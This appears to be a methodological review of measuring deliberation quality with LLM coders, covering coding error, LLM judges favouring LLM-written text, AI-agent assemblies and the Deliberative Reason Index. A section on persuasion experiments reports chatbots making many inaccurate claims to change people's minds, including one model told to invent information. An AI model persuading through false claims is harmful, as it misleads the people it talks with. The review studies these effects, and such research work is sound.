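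Models agreed most when they used the codebooks based on transcripts. Average Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.57 to 0.58 for these codebooks. It was 0.40 for the DQI, and only 0.08 for the DQI's measure of level of justification.

Part of that gain came from measuring different things. The transcript-based codebooks contain categories such as procedural decorum, on which the models agreed well (0.83 in one version), but none for level of justification or reciprocity. A researcher using them would get steadier scores but could miss a decline in reason-giving. The comparison also put the DQI at a disadvantage because it was designed for single speeches. The models scored segments of up to 1,500 words, in which several people might speak, and half of all turns were ten words or fewer.

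To test validity, the team compared each codebook's scores with an overall verdict on the debate. The correlations ranged from 0.59, for the DQI, to 0.66. But the verdict came from another LLM, GPT-6-luna. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of 50 test exchanges, after the team had discarded every exchange on which the annotators disagreed with each other, presumably the hard ones. The correlations therefore show mainly that one LLM's ratings of debate quality resemble those of six others.

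In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to code a much larger collection of 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. They compared several open-weight models, which anyone can download, and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and speed. They report that LLMs can reliably detect emotion and storytelling, which the original DQI leaves out. Such features are rare, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects them. If 2% of comments contain a story, a model that never finds one is still right 98% of the time.

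In their data, public speakers were mostly civil and gave reasons. Other users were ruder, more emotional and funnier, but they engaged more with each other. As in the House of Commons, average scores therefore depend on who is speaking. If politicians left X, average civility would fall and average reciprocity would rise, even if nobody changed how they wrote.

### How coding errors can reverse a trend

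Suppose the share of speakers who answer a counterargument truly falls from 20% to 17%. An LLM coder recognises 70% of real answers (its sensitivity is 0.7) and correctly rejects 90% of speeches that contain none (its specificity is 0.9). The share it reports is

sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

This gives 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 22% before the change and 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 20.2% after it. The measured fall is in the right direction, but it is 1.8 points when the true fall is 3. To detect the smaller fall, researchers would need about 8,100 speeches per period instead of 2,600, even if every speech were independent.

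A change in the error rate does more damage. A chatbot can add a line such as "some residents will worry about the cost", and a coder might count that as answering an objection. If fluent AI text lowers specificity to 0.87, the reported share becomes 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.13 × 0.83 = 22.7%, which makes a real decline look like a slight improvement.

If researchers corrected the result using the error rates they measured before chatbots arrived, they would get about 21%, which is still a rise. A small new check might not reveal the problem either. About 166 of 200 hand-coded speeches would contain no answer to a counterargument, which is enough to estimate specificity only to within about five percentage points.

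There is good evidence that LLM coders distort trends in practice. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had models label passages as expressing solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, a mixture or neither, and then pick a subtype. The best models matched the human consensus about as well as individual people did. But when the team added up the labels by decade, the best models' subtype trends had an average correlation of only about 0.5 with the trends from human coding.

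Some of the mistakes would also affect a study of debate quality. The models sometimes attributed a view to a speaker who was quoting it to attack it. This error accounted for 7.9% of the passages from 2015 onwards that they labelled as opposing solidarity, and two of the models made it mostly with speakers from the Greens and the Left. Quoting an opponent is part of answering a counterargument, so a model that makes this error could misjudge the speeches that matter most for reciprocity.

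Using several models did not solve the problem, because they tended to fail on the same passages. A vote among three models produced 1,112 errors, and all three models were wrong in 743 of them. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label almost half the time. These results suggest that the models' biases overlap a good deal. Shizgal and her co-authors, by contrast, argue that models from different companies have different biases, and so treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability.

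### Whether LLM coders favour LLM-written text

The specificity example assumed that AI text misleads the coder. The nearest evidence comes from studies of LLM judges, models that researchers use to rate the quality of writing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) summarises earlier findings that LLM judges often prefer LLM text to human text, and their own text to that of other models. These preferences may not be biases, since the preferred text may be better. Researchers need people's ratings of the same texts to tell which is the case.

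Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected such ratings for 100 human and 100 AI short stories, without telling anyone who had written them. People rated the two sets similarly. The LLM judge gave the AI stories higher average ratings on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them.

The size of the bias is harder to estimate. For novelty, people rated the AI stories 0.15 points higher than the human stories and the LLM rated them 0.70 points higher, an excess of 0.55. For overall creativity, the gaps were almost the same, at 0.11 for people and 0.10 for the LLM. But the LLM gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, so its gap could not have been larger.

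*LLM-REVal* (2025) studied research papers, which are closer to debate than fiction is, and reports that LLM reviewers preferred papers written by LLMs. Those papers used longer words and a more varied vocabulary but were shorter overall, so a preference for longer text cannot explain the result. Formatting can also affect LLM judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with text in markdown, which had the headings and bullet points common in chatbot answers. People chose the markdown version 57% of the time, and four of the five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human figure comes from two people judging 30 pairs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

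Other results are less worrying. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded reports on sentencing that it had written and gave them slightly lower marks than people did. It was not lenient towards its own work, though it might have marked reports by people even more harshly. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested for another kind of favouritism by changing the supposed author's name. A Claude model gave higher scores to texts labelled as the work of a rival company's model, while a Gemini model gave them lower scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing names before coding.

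LLM coders seem likely to favour LLM text, but none of these studies used a debate codebook, so we don't know how much this would affect scores for justification or respect. Even a moderate bias of 0.3 points would raise the average score by 0.09 if the AI share of the text rose from zero to 30%. That would hide almost all of the 0.1-point fall in the sample-size example.

Researchers could measure the bias before relying on a coder. They would have an LLM reword human comments without changing the arguments, then check whether the coder's scores rise more than the scores given by people who read both versions. LLM-REVal used a similar rewording step on research papers.

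### When the tool changes or disappears

Scores also stop being comparable over time if the model doing the coding changes partway through. Companies regularly update or withdraw the models behind their services. If an update makes the model score one speech in ten as 2 instead of 1, the average justification score rises by 0.1 even if the speeches are no different in quality. Liu warns that later versions of the models will not exactly reproduce the thesis's agreement figures, and published the individual codes for that reason.

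Google's Perspective API is a severe example of this problem. Researchers have used it for years to score comments for toxicity, often as a measure of incivility. Google sometimes retrained the underlying model without announcing it, which shifted their results. Jigsaw, the Google unit responsible for the API, will shut it down after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for larger quotas in February, so a team with a large archive may not be able to score it before the deadline.

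Researchers with Perspective scores from before ChatGPT therefore won't be able to score comments from 2027 in the same way. If the old comments still exist, the safest solution is to rescore the whole series with a new tool. If they don't, researchers can use the remaining weeks to run both tools on a sample of recent comments and estimate how to convert scores from one to the other. The sample should include AI-generated comments, because the conversion may fail later if the two tools score them differently.

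### What keeps the series comparable

Researchers can prevent changes in the tool by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the same copy, prompt and settings throughout. They may lose little accuracy, since Kostikova and her co-authors found no significant difference between GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B in any of their tests.

A frozen coder can still become less accurate as language changes. In the German study, every model did worse on older debates, and in those from 1867 to 1900 the models too often labelled passages as expressing neither solidarity nor opposition. Chatbots could change the language of debate much faster than it changed over the period studied. Freezing the coder therefore deals with updates and closures, but not with the specificity problem.

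To correct the LLM coder's errors, people have to code a fresh random sample from every period. In the simplest version, researchers subtract the human average for the sample from the LLM's average for the same sample, then subtract the result from the LLM's average for the whole period. In the counterargument example, the LLM's figure is 2 percentage points too high before chatbots and 5.7 points too high afterwards. Subtracting these errors gives the true figures of 20% and 17%.

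A more refined version, called design-based supervised learning, has the best evidence of the remedies here. Kostikova and her co-authors tested it on 2,184 passages that people had coded. They used the human codes for about a fifth of the passages, spread evenly over 14 decades, to correct the LLM labels for the rest, and repeated this 300 times with different samples. The typical error in each label's share per decade fell from 0.077 to 0.042 for the main categories and from 0.086 to 0.040 for the subtypes.

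Researchers would still need to code many speeches by hand. To detect the fall from 20% to 17% with human coding alone, they would need about 2,600 speeches per period. With the coder from that example, an unlimited supply of machine-coded speeches and the best possible correction, they would still need to hand-code about 1,800. A more accurate coder would reduce that number much further, so improving the codebook may help more than adding another million comments.

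Human coders' standards can drift too, as Liu's two coders suggest. To guard against this, the same people should code speeches from all periods in random order, with dates, names and formatting removed. Each new round should also include some speeches from earlier rounds. If the coders score those speeches differently than before, their standards have changed.

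## Groups of AI agents that score as well as citizens

Checking an LLM coder against trained people brings its scores closer to theirs, but the scores still reflect only the text. They measure public deliberation only if a discussion needs people exchanging reasons to score well. Researchers can test this by scoring a discussion with no human participants.

In Maurice Flechtner's paper *The Deliberative Deficit*, groups of five AI agents discussed questions that citizens' assemblies had considered, such as Swiss health care and the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their discussions got an average AQuA score of 2.939, compared with 2.980 for the EuroPolis discussion among European citizens. If those averages held in an online forum, replacing every citizen with AI agents would lower the forum's score by only 0.04 points.

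### How the agents deliberated

The study covered 12 topics and 11 model configurations. Nine used five copies of a single model from the GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 families, and two combined models from different families. Flechtner ran every combination of topic and configuration five times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 12 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs.

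In 660 of these runs, the agents only filled in a survey twice, to show how much their answers changed without any discussion. The other 1,320 runs included a discussion. In half of them, the agents were told only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. In the other half, they were also told to be respectful, give reasons, aim for the common good and engage with each other's arguments. These extra instructions closely match what DQI coders look for, and anyone flooding a consultation could give them to a chatbot.

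The agents spoke in random order over two rounds, and each could read everything said before its turn. They gave many reasons, acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing separate parts of the same position. AQuA rates contributions one by one, so its scores cannot show that all five speakers hold the same view.

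### How close the scores are

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, a conference paper on the same experiment, calls the AI and human scores "statistically indistinguishable", but this does not show that they are equal. The p-value was 0.052 after correcting for multiple tests, barely above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a larger sample might well have put it below.

The citizens probably scored slightly higher than the AI agents, but the difference is too small to help anyone tell the two kinds of discussion apart. Treating all the scores as independent gives a 95% range of about 0.01 to 0.07 points for the citizens' lead. If correlation between scores on the same topic doubled the uncertainty, the range would be −0.02 to 0.10, where a negative value means the agents scored higher. Even 0.10 is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of the human scores (0.431).

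The AI scores also varied much less than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 compared with 0.431. Averaging may explain this gap, which *The Deliberative Deficit* treats as a difference between AI and human discourse. The AI figures are for whole sessions, while the 910 human scores appear to be for single contributions. If each session score were the average of ten contributions that varied independently and as much as the human ones, session scores would have a standard deviation of 0.431 / √10 = 0.136.

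The human text is also a poor match for the AI text. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues report in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (2016) that the participants, who met in Brussels in May 2009, talked through simultaneous interpreters. The AI agents wrote their contributions and discussed other topics. Interpreted and transcribed speech may score lower than fluent writing, even when the thinking is just as good. Flechtner would need transcripts from the original 12 assemblies to show that agents match citizens on the same questions.

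These problems matter a great deal for ranking AI agents against citizens, but less for judging AQuA. No citizen gave, heard or weighed a reason in those 1,320 sessions, yet AQuA rated the sessions about as highly as an event designed for careful discussion. A forum's AQuA score could therefore hold steady after ChatGPT's release even if deliberation among its human members declined.

No human coders applied the full DQI in the test. Coders who did would leave respect for counterarguments blank in many of these sessions, because the agents seldom raised any, and might notice the gap. They would probably still give the agents high scores for justification and respect for groups.

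Such scores can still be meaningful when the speakers are people. At EuroPolis, participants changed their minds more often when the discussion contained rational justification. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which used an LLM to help code 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups, reports a similar pattern. The support that people expressed for a proposal predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, and the link was stronger when they justified their statements well. New arguments did not strengthen it. Well-justified talk therefore seems to be connected with what people in human groups end up thinking, but a researcher cannot assume the same connection when a chatbot has supplied the justification.

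### Measuring what people think before and after

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) avoids this problem by surveying the participants instead of scoring their words. It is based on the idea that people who have reasoned well together may still disagree, but the more similarly two of them see an issue, the more similar their policy preferences should be.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, calculate the index from a two-part survey. Participants say how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, about the issue. They also rank a list of policy options, usually fewer than ten.

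Suppose the parent, the baker and a teacher from the school take such a survey about the street closure. The considerations might include "drivers put children in danger here" and "local shops depend on passing trade". The five options might range from closing the street all day to leaving it open. A researcher would then calculate the index as follows:

1. For each pair of people, calculate the Spearman correlation between their answers on the considerations. This is 1 if they put the statements in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.
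2. Do the same for their rankings of the policy options.
3. Take the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.
4. Combine the gaps for all pairs using the formula below.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and teacher | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Parent and baker | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Teacher and baker | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × (sum of the gaps)

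For these three people, this gives 1 − (2/3) × 0.8 = 0.467.

Now suppose that after the hearing the teacher and the baker still see the issue differently (−0.3), but now realise they want different things, so their agreement on the options falls from 0.1 to −0.3. This closes the gap between the two figures, and the DRI rises to 0.733. It rises even though the group is now more divided about what to do, because its members' preferences fit their views of the problem better.

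In a real example, a jury of 12 citizens in Queensland, Australia, discussed what to do about a rough track through the Daintree rainforest, with options ranging from paving it to closing it. Their DRI was −0.07 before the discussion and 0.49 afterwards. The first score was low because they agreed on many considerations but not on what to do, which Niemeyer and his co-authors blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests.

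That was an extreme case, but the index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the survey twice. Participants answered in private, so they had little to gain from pretending to agree. But all 19 forums were in Western countries, and information alone can raise the index somewhat.

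*The Deliberative Deficit* states that the formula keeps the DRI between −1 and 1, but two correlations can differ by as much as 2, which would give 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. This is unlikely to affect the results, since most real groups score between 0 and 1. Comparing studies is riskier, because the software that Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) describe in *deliberr* offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, and researchers have to use the same one throughout.

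### Small gains among agents that already agreed

With the detailed instructions, discussion raised the AI groups' DRI by 0.029 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.076). In the human assemblies, it raised DRI by 0.099 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.196), more than three times as much. Both intervals are wide, so the true difference could be much smaller than the estimated one. With the basic instructions, the agents' gain was even smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

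Results also varied widely by topic. The agents gained about 0.24 on the Fremantle bridge, a practical local question, but their scores fell on Swiss health care and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner suggests that agents do worse where people disagree about values, which is plausible but hard to establish with only 12 topics.

The comparison favours the citizens because assemblies often meet for days, while the agents had two rounds. The models also date from 2025. Longer discussions or newer models might bring the agents' DRI closer to the human figure, but neither would make AQuA better at detecting that no citizens were present.

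The DRI has a blind spot of its own. Three people who gave identical answers to every question would score a perfect 1 without exchanging a word. Flechtner therefore also measures diversity, as the average distance between two members' survey answers after putting all the questions on a common scale:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their answers).

On diversity, the human assemblies started at 18.8 and the AI groups at about 6.5, roughly a third as high. Mixing models from different companies raised the AI figure only to about 9.5. Flechtner attributes the gap to the models having learned from overlapping text and gone through similar training, so they start with much of the shared understanding that citizens have to work out together.

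Discussion also made citizens' answers more alike, with average distance falling from 18.78 to 17.57. The agents' answers became slightly less alike, with average distance rising from 6.51 to 6.77 under the detailed instructions and from 6.56 to 6.93 under the basic ones. The agents' low starting distance is a stronger finding than this reversal, which the paper emphasizes, because agents that already give nearly the same answers have little room to converge, and small random changes will tend to push them apart.

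In open forums too, if a thousand residents ask the same few chatbots to draft their comments on the school street, each comment may be well argued while the range of arguments shrinks. An average quality score would not show this loss, so a study of AI's effects should also measure how much contributions differ.

### Giving the agents different opinions

The agents may have been alike only because they all got the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a pilot with 60 discussions, covering three topics and two models. For each topic, a clustering algorithm sorted real assembly members into five groups by their views. An LLM then wrote a profile of each group's opinions, and each of the five agents received one to adopt.

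Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI fell by 0.058, a change that could easily be due to chance. Agreement on the considerations rose by 0.066 among the agents and 0.077 among people. Agreement on the policy options fell by 0.008 among the agents but rose by 0.104 among people. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their values to fit their preferences, while citizens adjusted their preferences to fit their values.

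A rise in agreement on considerations does not show that preferences caused it, so the pilot can't establish that they did. The prompt also told agents to hold their assigned viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, which would discourage them from changing their views.

The groups were also more extreme than a real assembly. On energy policy, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 participants, but each cluster got one agent, so three of the five agents represented the views of only five people. The pilot shows that assigning different opinions to agents is easy but does not by itself produce human-like deliberation. A fairer test would give popular views more agents and let agents abandon their assigned views.

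The paper also draws on a 2025 study by Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri, who gave DRI surveys from 24 deliberations to 54 models individually and compared their answers with those of the 526 people who had taken part. The average DRI score was 0.18 for models and 0.34 for people, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 deliberations. But 31 of the 54 models performed about as well as people on average, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher than the others.

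In that study, the people answered after deliberating together, while the models had not seen any of the discussion. A person who had missed the assembly might also have scored lower than its members. The result is a good reason not to let a chatbot stand in for absent citizens, but it does not show how well a model could reason if it had seen the discussion.

### What it would take to survey an open public

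If the DRI comes closer to measuring deliberation than a text score does, researchers might want to use it on town forums or Reddit, but they would need a new survey for every topic. Flechtner (2025), in an earlier master's thesis, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, describes how researchers usually find the considerations that matter through interviews, an analysis of media coverage and consultations with stakeholders. Leaving out a consideration can distort the score. If the survey about the school street never mentioned deliveries, the baker's preferences could look inconsistent even though they were reasonable.

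The thesis presents a method for drafting the statements from news articles with an LLM. It could save much of this work, but it would not help organisers find participants. The organisers of a Swiss assembly on health costs, where Flechtner tried the method, contacted 22,000 people to select 100.

To measure what a debate does to its participants, researchers have to survey the same people before and after it. That is difficult even in an organised forum, and the analysis by Niemeyer and his co-authors covers only 387 of 722 participants. In an open forum, nobody knows who will join a debate until it has started, and many people post once and leave. Some respondents might also have a chatbot fill in the survey.

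The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. In one climate forum, the most committed sceptics left once they saw that their views would not prevail, and the group's deliberative reason improved. On Reddit, many AI posts could raise the DRI in the same way if they drove away everyone with an unusual opinion. Researchers would have to report how many people left and what those people had thought at the start.

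A single survey can still give a rough picture of how well the wider public reasons, and repeating it with new random samples would show a trend. But Niemeyer and colleagues note that scores are strictly comparable only when the survey is the same, and a list of considerations written today may miss the main arguments of 2030. For most debates, the DRI, like the Listening Quality Index, cannot provide a baseline from before ChatGPT.

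### Well-justified claims that are wrong

A text score can also be as high for a false reason as for a true one, even if a real person wrote every word. The DQI, for example, does not require evidence. If the parent writes that drivers have hit two children outside the school, her justification scores 2, and it would still score 2 if a chatbot changed the number to nine.

Large experiments on persuasion suggest this could be a serious problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change the person's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The team used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations,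 and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive approach was to supply a lot of information. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, while models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well. Across all experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

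The extra claims were often less accurate. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified as the most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with overall averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

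Nobody scored these conversations with the DQI, but a message full of claims in support of a policy will often contain the two complete justifications needed for the top code. The inaccurate claims would not lower the message's score.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. Training models on earlier successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without changing how persuasive the models were. An informative and accurate chatbot therefore looks possible, but a justification score could not distinguish it from an informative and inaccurate one.

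Changes of opinion would not be a safer measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. People who change their minds after such a conversation may have heard better arguments, or just more claims than they could check in nine minutes. It is less certain how often people change their minds this way outside experiments, because participants were paid and might not otherwise choose to argue about politics with a chatbot.

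Researchers could at least score accuracy separately. They could apply the same kind of automated fact-checking to a sample of comments from each period, with people checking some of the results. If justification scores rose while the share of accurate claims fell, that would be evidence of a decline the DQI would miss. This would work best for national issues with plenty of published evidence, because a web search may not reveal local facts such as how many children drivers have hit outside one primary school.

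## Records of debate from before chatbots

Researchers need to know how any feature of debate they score was already changing before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Two studies provide long records. *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches* (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) covers speeches from 1879 to 2022. The language of evidence in Congress had been declining for more than 45 years when ChatGPT appeared. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) covers about 500 million online comments written between 1989 and early 2023, a period in which some patterns of hostility hardly changed.

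### Evidence and intuition in Congress

Aroyehun and his co-authors wanted to know how far politicians appeal to facts and data, and how far to feelings and personal conviction. They drew up a list of 49 evidence words, including "fact", "data" and "research", and a list of 35 intuition words, including "believe", "guess" and "common sense". They then removed procedural remarks and scored the remaining 8.4 million speeches in five steps:

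1. Train a model on the speeches that turns every word into a vector, a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.
2. Average the vectors of the evidence words, and separately those of the intuition words.
3. Split long speeches into passages of about 150 words, and average the vectors of the content words in each passage.
4. Measure how close each passage is to the two averages from step 2, adjust for length, and put both results on a common scale.
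5. Subtract the closeness to intuition from the closeness to evidence.

The result is the evidence-minus-intuition score, which is positive when the language is closer to evidence than to intuition. A passage can score highly without containing any of the listed words if its words tend to appear in contexts similar to theirs.

To check the score, the team had 156 people rate 592 passages. The score correctly ordered pairs of passages, one judged evidence-based and the other intuition-based, about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 90% or more for passages from 1959 to 2008, but about 60% for some of the early decades and 74% for passages from 2019 onwards.

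The score dipped around 1900 and again in the early 1930s, rose from the 1940s, and peaked at 0.358 in the 1975–76 session. After that, a straight line falling by 0.032 per two-year session accounts for 93% of the variation. Over the 23 sessions to 2021–22, the line falls by 0.74, more than four times the standard deviation of session scores across the whole record (0.174). ChatGPT came out about a month before the last session ended, so chatbots can't have caused the decline.

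The same decline appeared in both parties and both chambers. It also looked very similar when the team weighted every topic equally, so a change in what Congress talks about does not explain it.

It is less clear that Congress was reasoning worse. The 2024 preprint of *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches* gives a positive score to a senator's question about the layout of a comparative table and a negative score to a tribute to a former colleague who had died. Neither score is much evidence of how well anyone argued. The list of intuition words also contains "wrong", "mistaken" and "doubt", so politicians may score lower for challenging an opponent. Because the score depends on vocabulary, a chatbot that fills a speech with "research" and "findings" would probably raise it.

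### What else changed after the 1970s

The score was lower when the two parties voted further apart (a correlation of −0.615) and higher when Congress was more productive (0.836 with an index that combines the number and importance of laws). Its correlation with the income share of the richest 1% two years later was −0.948.

Two unrelated series can easily show correlations like these if both trend for decades. If chatbot use keeps growing and the score keeps falling, those two will also correlate strongly. Aroyehun and colleagues partly address this by including the previous session's values in their models. Evidence-based language still helped to predict inequality, but adding it raised the share of variation explained only from 92% to 95%. They say their findings do not establish causes.

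Television is one plausible cause of more emotional debate in Congress. The cable network C-SPAN began broadcasting House debates in 1979 and Senate debates in 1986, so researchers can compare the two chambers over the seven years when only the House was televised. Gennaro and Ash (2022), in *Televised Debates and Emotionality in Politics*, did this and found that emotional language increased in the House relative to the Senate. Gennaro and Ash (2026), in *The C-SPAN Effect*, also use differences in C-SPAN's channel number across cable systems, because people watch a channel more when its number is low. House members from districts where a low number raised C-SPAN's audience spoke more emotionally, particularly if their seats were competitive.

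But the decline in evidence-based language began before 1979, so cameras cannot have started it, though they may have added to it. A similar test for AI would need two chambers or forums that began using chatbots several years apart.

### Telling a break from a trend

Suppose a researcher compares the average congressional score for the two sessions before ChatGPT (2019–22) with the average for the two after it (2023–26). If the decline that began in the 1970s continued at 0.032 per session, the second average would be 0.064 lower, and the researcher would wrongly blame AI. Comparing four sessions on each side would double the error to 0.128. Either drop would look highly significant because each session contains at least 35,000 speeches.

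A better approach is to project the earlier trend forward and look for a departure from it. The usual model is

score = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − t₀),

where t is time, t₀ is the date when chatbots arrived, and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old trend is b, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the slope. If AI had no effect and nothing else changed, c and d would both be close to zero.

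Since ChatGPT's release, Congress has held only one full session and most of a second. One score per session gives two data points, which are too few to test for both a jump and a new slope, because some combination of jump and slope will fit any two points perfectly. Monthly scores would provide more points, but researchers would have to account for elections and other regular events that change how politicians talk.

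The projection is also uncertain. The published slope and fit imply that session scores typically differed from the trend line by about 0.065, so the 95% range for the next session's score extends about 0.15 either side of the projection. AI could lower the score by four times the normal fall for a session and the result could still be within that range. The true range is probably wider, because scores are strongly correlated from one session to the next, so a chance drop can last for years.

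Even a clear break in the trend would not prove that AI was responsible. Anyone extending the post-war trend in 1976 would have wrongly predicted that evidence-based language would keep rising. A statistical search places the turning point in 1973–74, and chatbots played no part in it. Republicans' scores also dropped steeply in 2021–22, to a median of −0.753 compared with −0.435 for Democrats, and people could easily have blamed chatbots if that drop had come one session later.

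Researchers who find a break in the record in 2023 can run the same test on dates when nothing relevant happened. If dates such as 1995 or 2009 often produce breaks as large, the 2023 break is weak evidence that chatbots changed public debate.

### Three decades of online hostility

Avalle and colleagues measured the toxicity of comments on Usenet (a discussion system that dates from 1979), Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Telegram, Gab and Voat. They used Google's Perspective API, which scores each comment from 0 to 1 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They counted any comment scoring above 0.6 as toxic, which they took to mean that at least six in ten readers would find it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute such readings, arguing that the scores do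 not correspond to any real-world quantity.

The share of toxic comments ranged from 1% on Reddit's science forum to 19% in Voat's news and politics sections, and was below 10% in most of the 25 datasets. In nearly all of them, longer threads had a higher share. Within a thread, the share stayed roughly level throughout, and participation declined in much the same way whether the thread was toxic or not. These patterns were similar on Usenet in the 1990s and on Twitter in the 2020s. They also remained when the team used a lower toxicity cut-off or other classifiers.

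The team suggests that disagreement explains the link between thread length and toxicity. In four datasets, they could estimate users' political leanings from the news outlets they liked or shared. Longer threads had participants with more varied leanings and were also more toxic. If the cause is how people behave when they disagree, it makes sense that the pattern persisted through so many changes of platform. But the link is only a correlation, and other differences between long and short threads could contribute to it.

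The finding of stability applies to these patterns, not to the overall level of toxicity, which the study does not track from year to year. The data would not support a year-by-year comparison anyway. About 75% of the comments come from one collection of Facebook news pages that ends in August 2016. All comments from before 2006 come from Usenet, which supplies just over 1% of the total, and the Usenet data stop before those from any other platform begin. The Reddit data start only in 2018. Toxic comments made up 9% of Usenet's news group and 7% of Twitter's news threads, but these comments came from different people, under different rules, at least 14 years apart.

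Other long-term studies have found changes. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013, about a decade before ChatGPT, they tended to become more toxic. This is compatible with the findings of Avalle and his co-authors, who studied threads rather than changes in individuals over the years. Several members of Avalle's team also found that the language of comments had become simpler (*Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time*, Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024).

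Perspective's unannounced updates and coming closure make it hard to extend the toxicity record past 2022. Hartmann and his co-authors describe a case in which rescoring the same texts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. In a comparison over time, such a change could look like a large improvement in civility. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which should help researchers calibrate a replacement.

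### How an average can fall when nobody changes

Suppose the parent and the baker both post in the town's online forum about the school street. The parent's comments always score 2 for level of justification, and the baker's always score 1.

| | Score per comment | Comments in 2021 | Comments in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Baker | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Forum average | | 1.75 | 1.25 |

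The average falls by 0.5, although both argue as well as before. If each had improved by 0.2, the average would still have fallen, to 1.45.

To separate the two effects, researchers can split the change in the average into two sums over all speakers:

change = sum of (old share × change in score) + sum of (change in share × new score).

The parent's share of the comments falls from 75% to 25%, and the baker's rises from 25% to 75%. The first sum is zero because neither score changed. The second is (−0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, which accounts for the whole fall.

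*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found that the average Reddit comment became 15% shorter between 2008 and 2013. Yet people who had joined in 2008 were writing comments 14% longer by 2013, and none of the groups that joined from 2009 to 2012 was writing shorter comments than in its first year. The average fell because newcomers wrote shorter comments and there were more of them every year. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends that researchers routinely test for it by splitting their data into groups.

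The quality of parliamentary debate can also change because the speakers change. In *A Decline in the Quality of Debate?*, Wyss, Beste and Bächtiger found that arguments in Swiss parliamentary debates on immigration became less complex between 1968 and 2014. The rise of the Swiss People's Party drove the decline, and its style hardly spread to other parties. In the US, Gennaro and Ash found that the arrival of cameras favoured the election of newer, more emotional politicians, so television may have affected Congress partly by changing who was elected.

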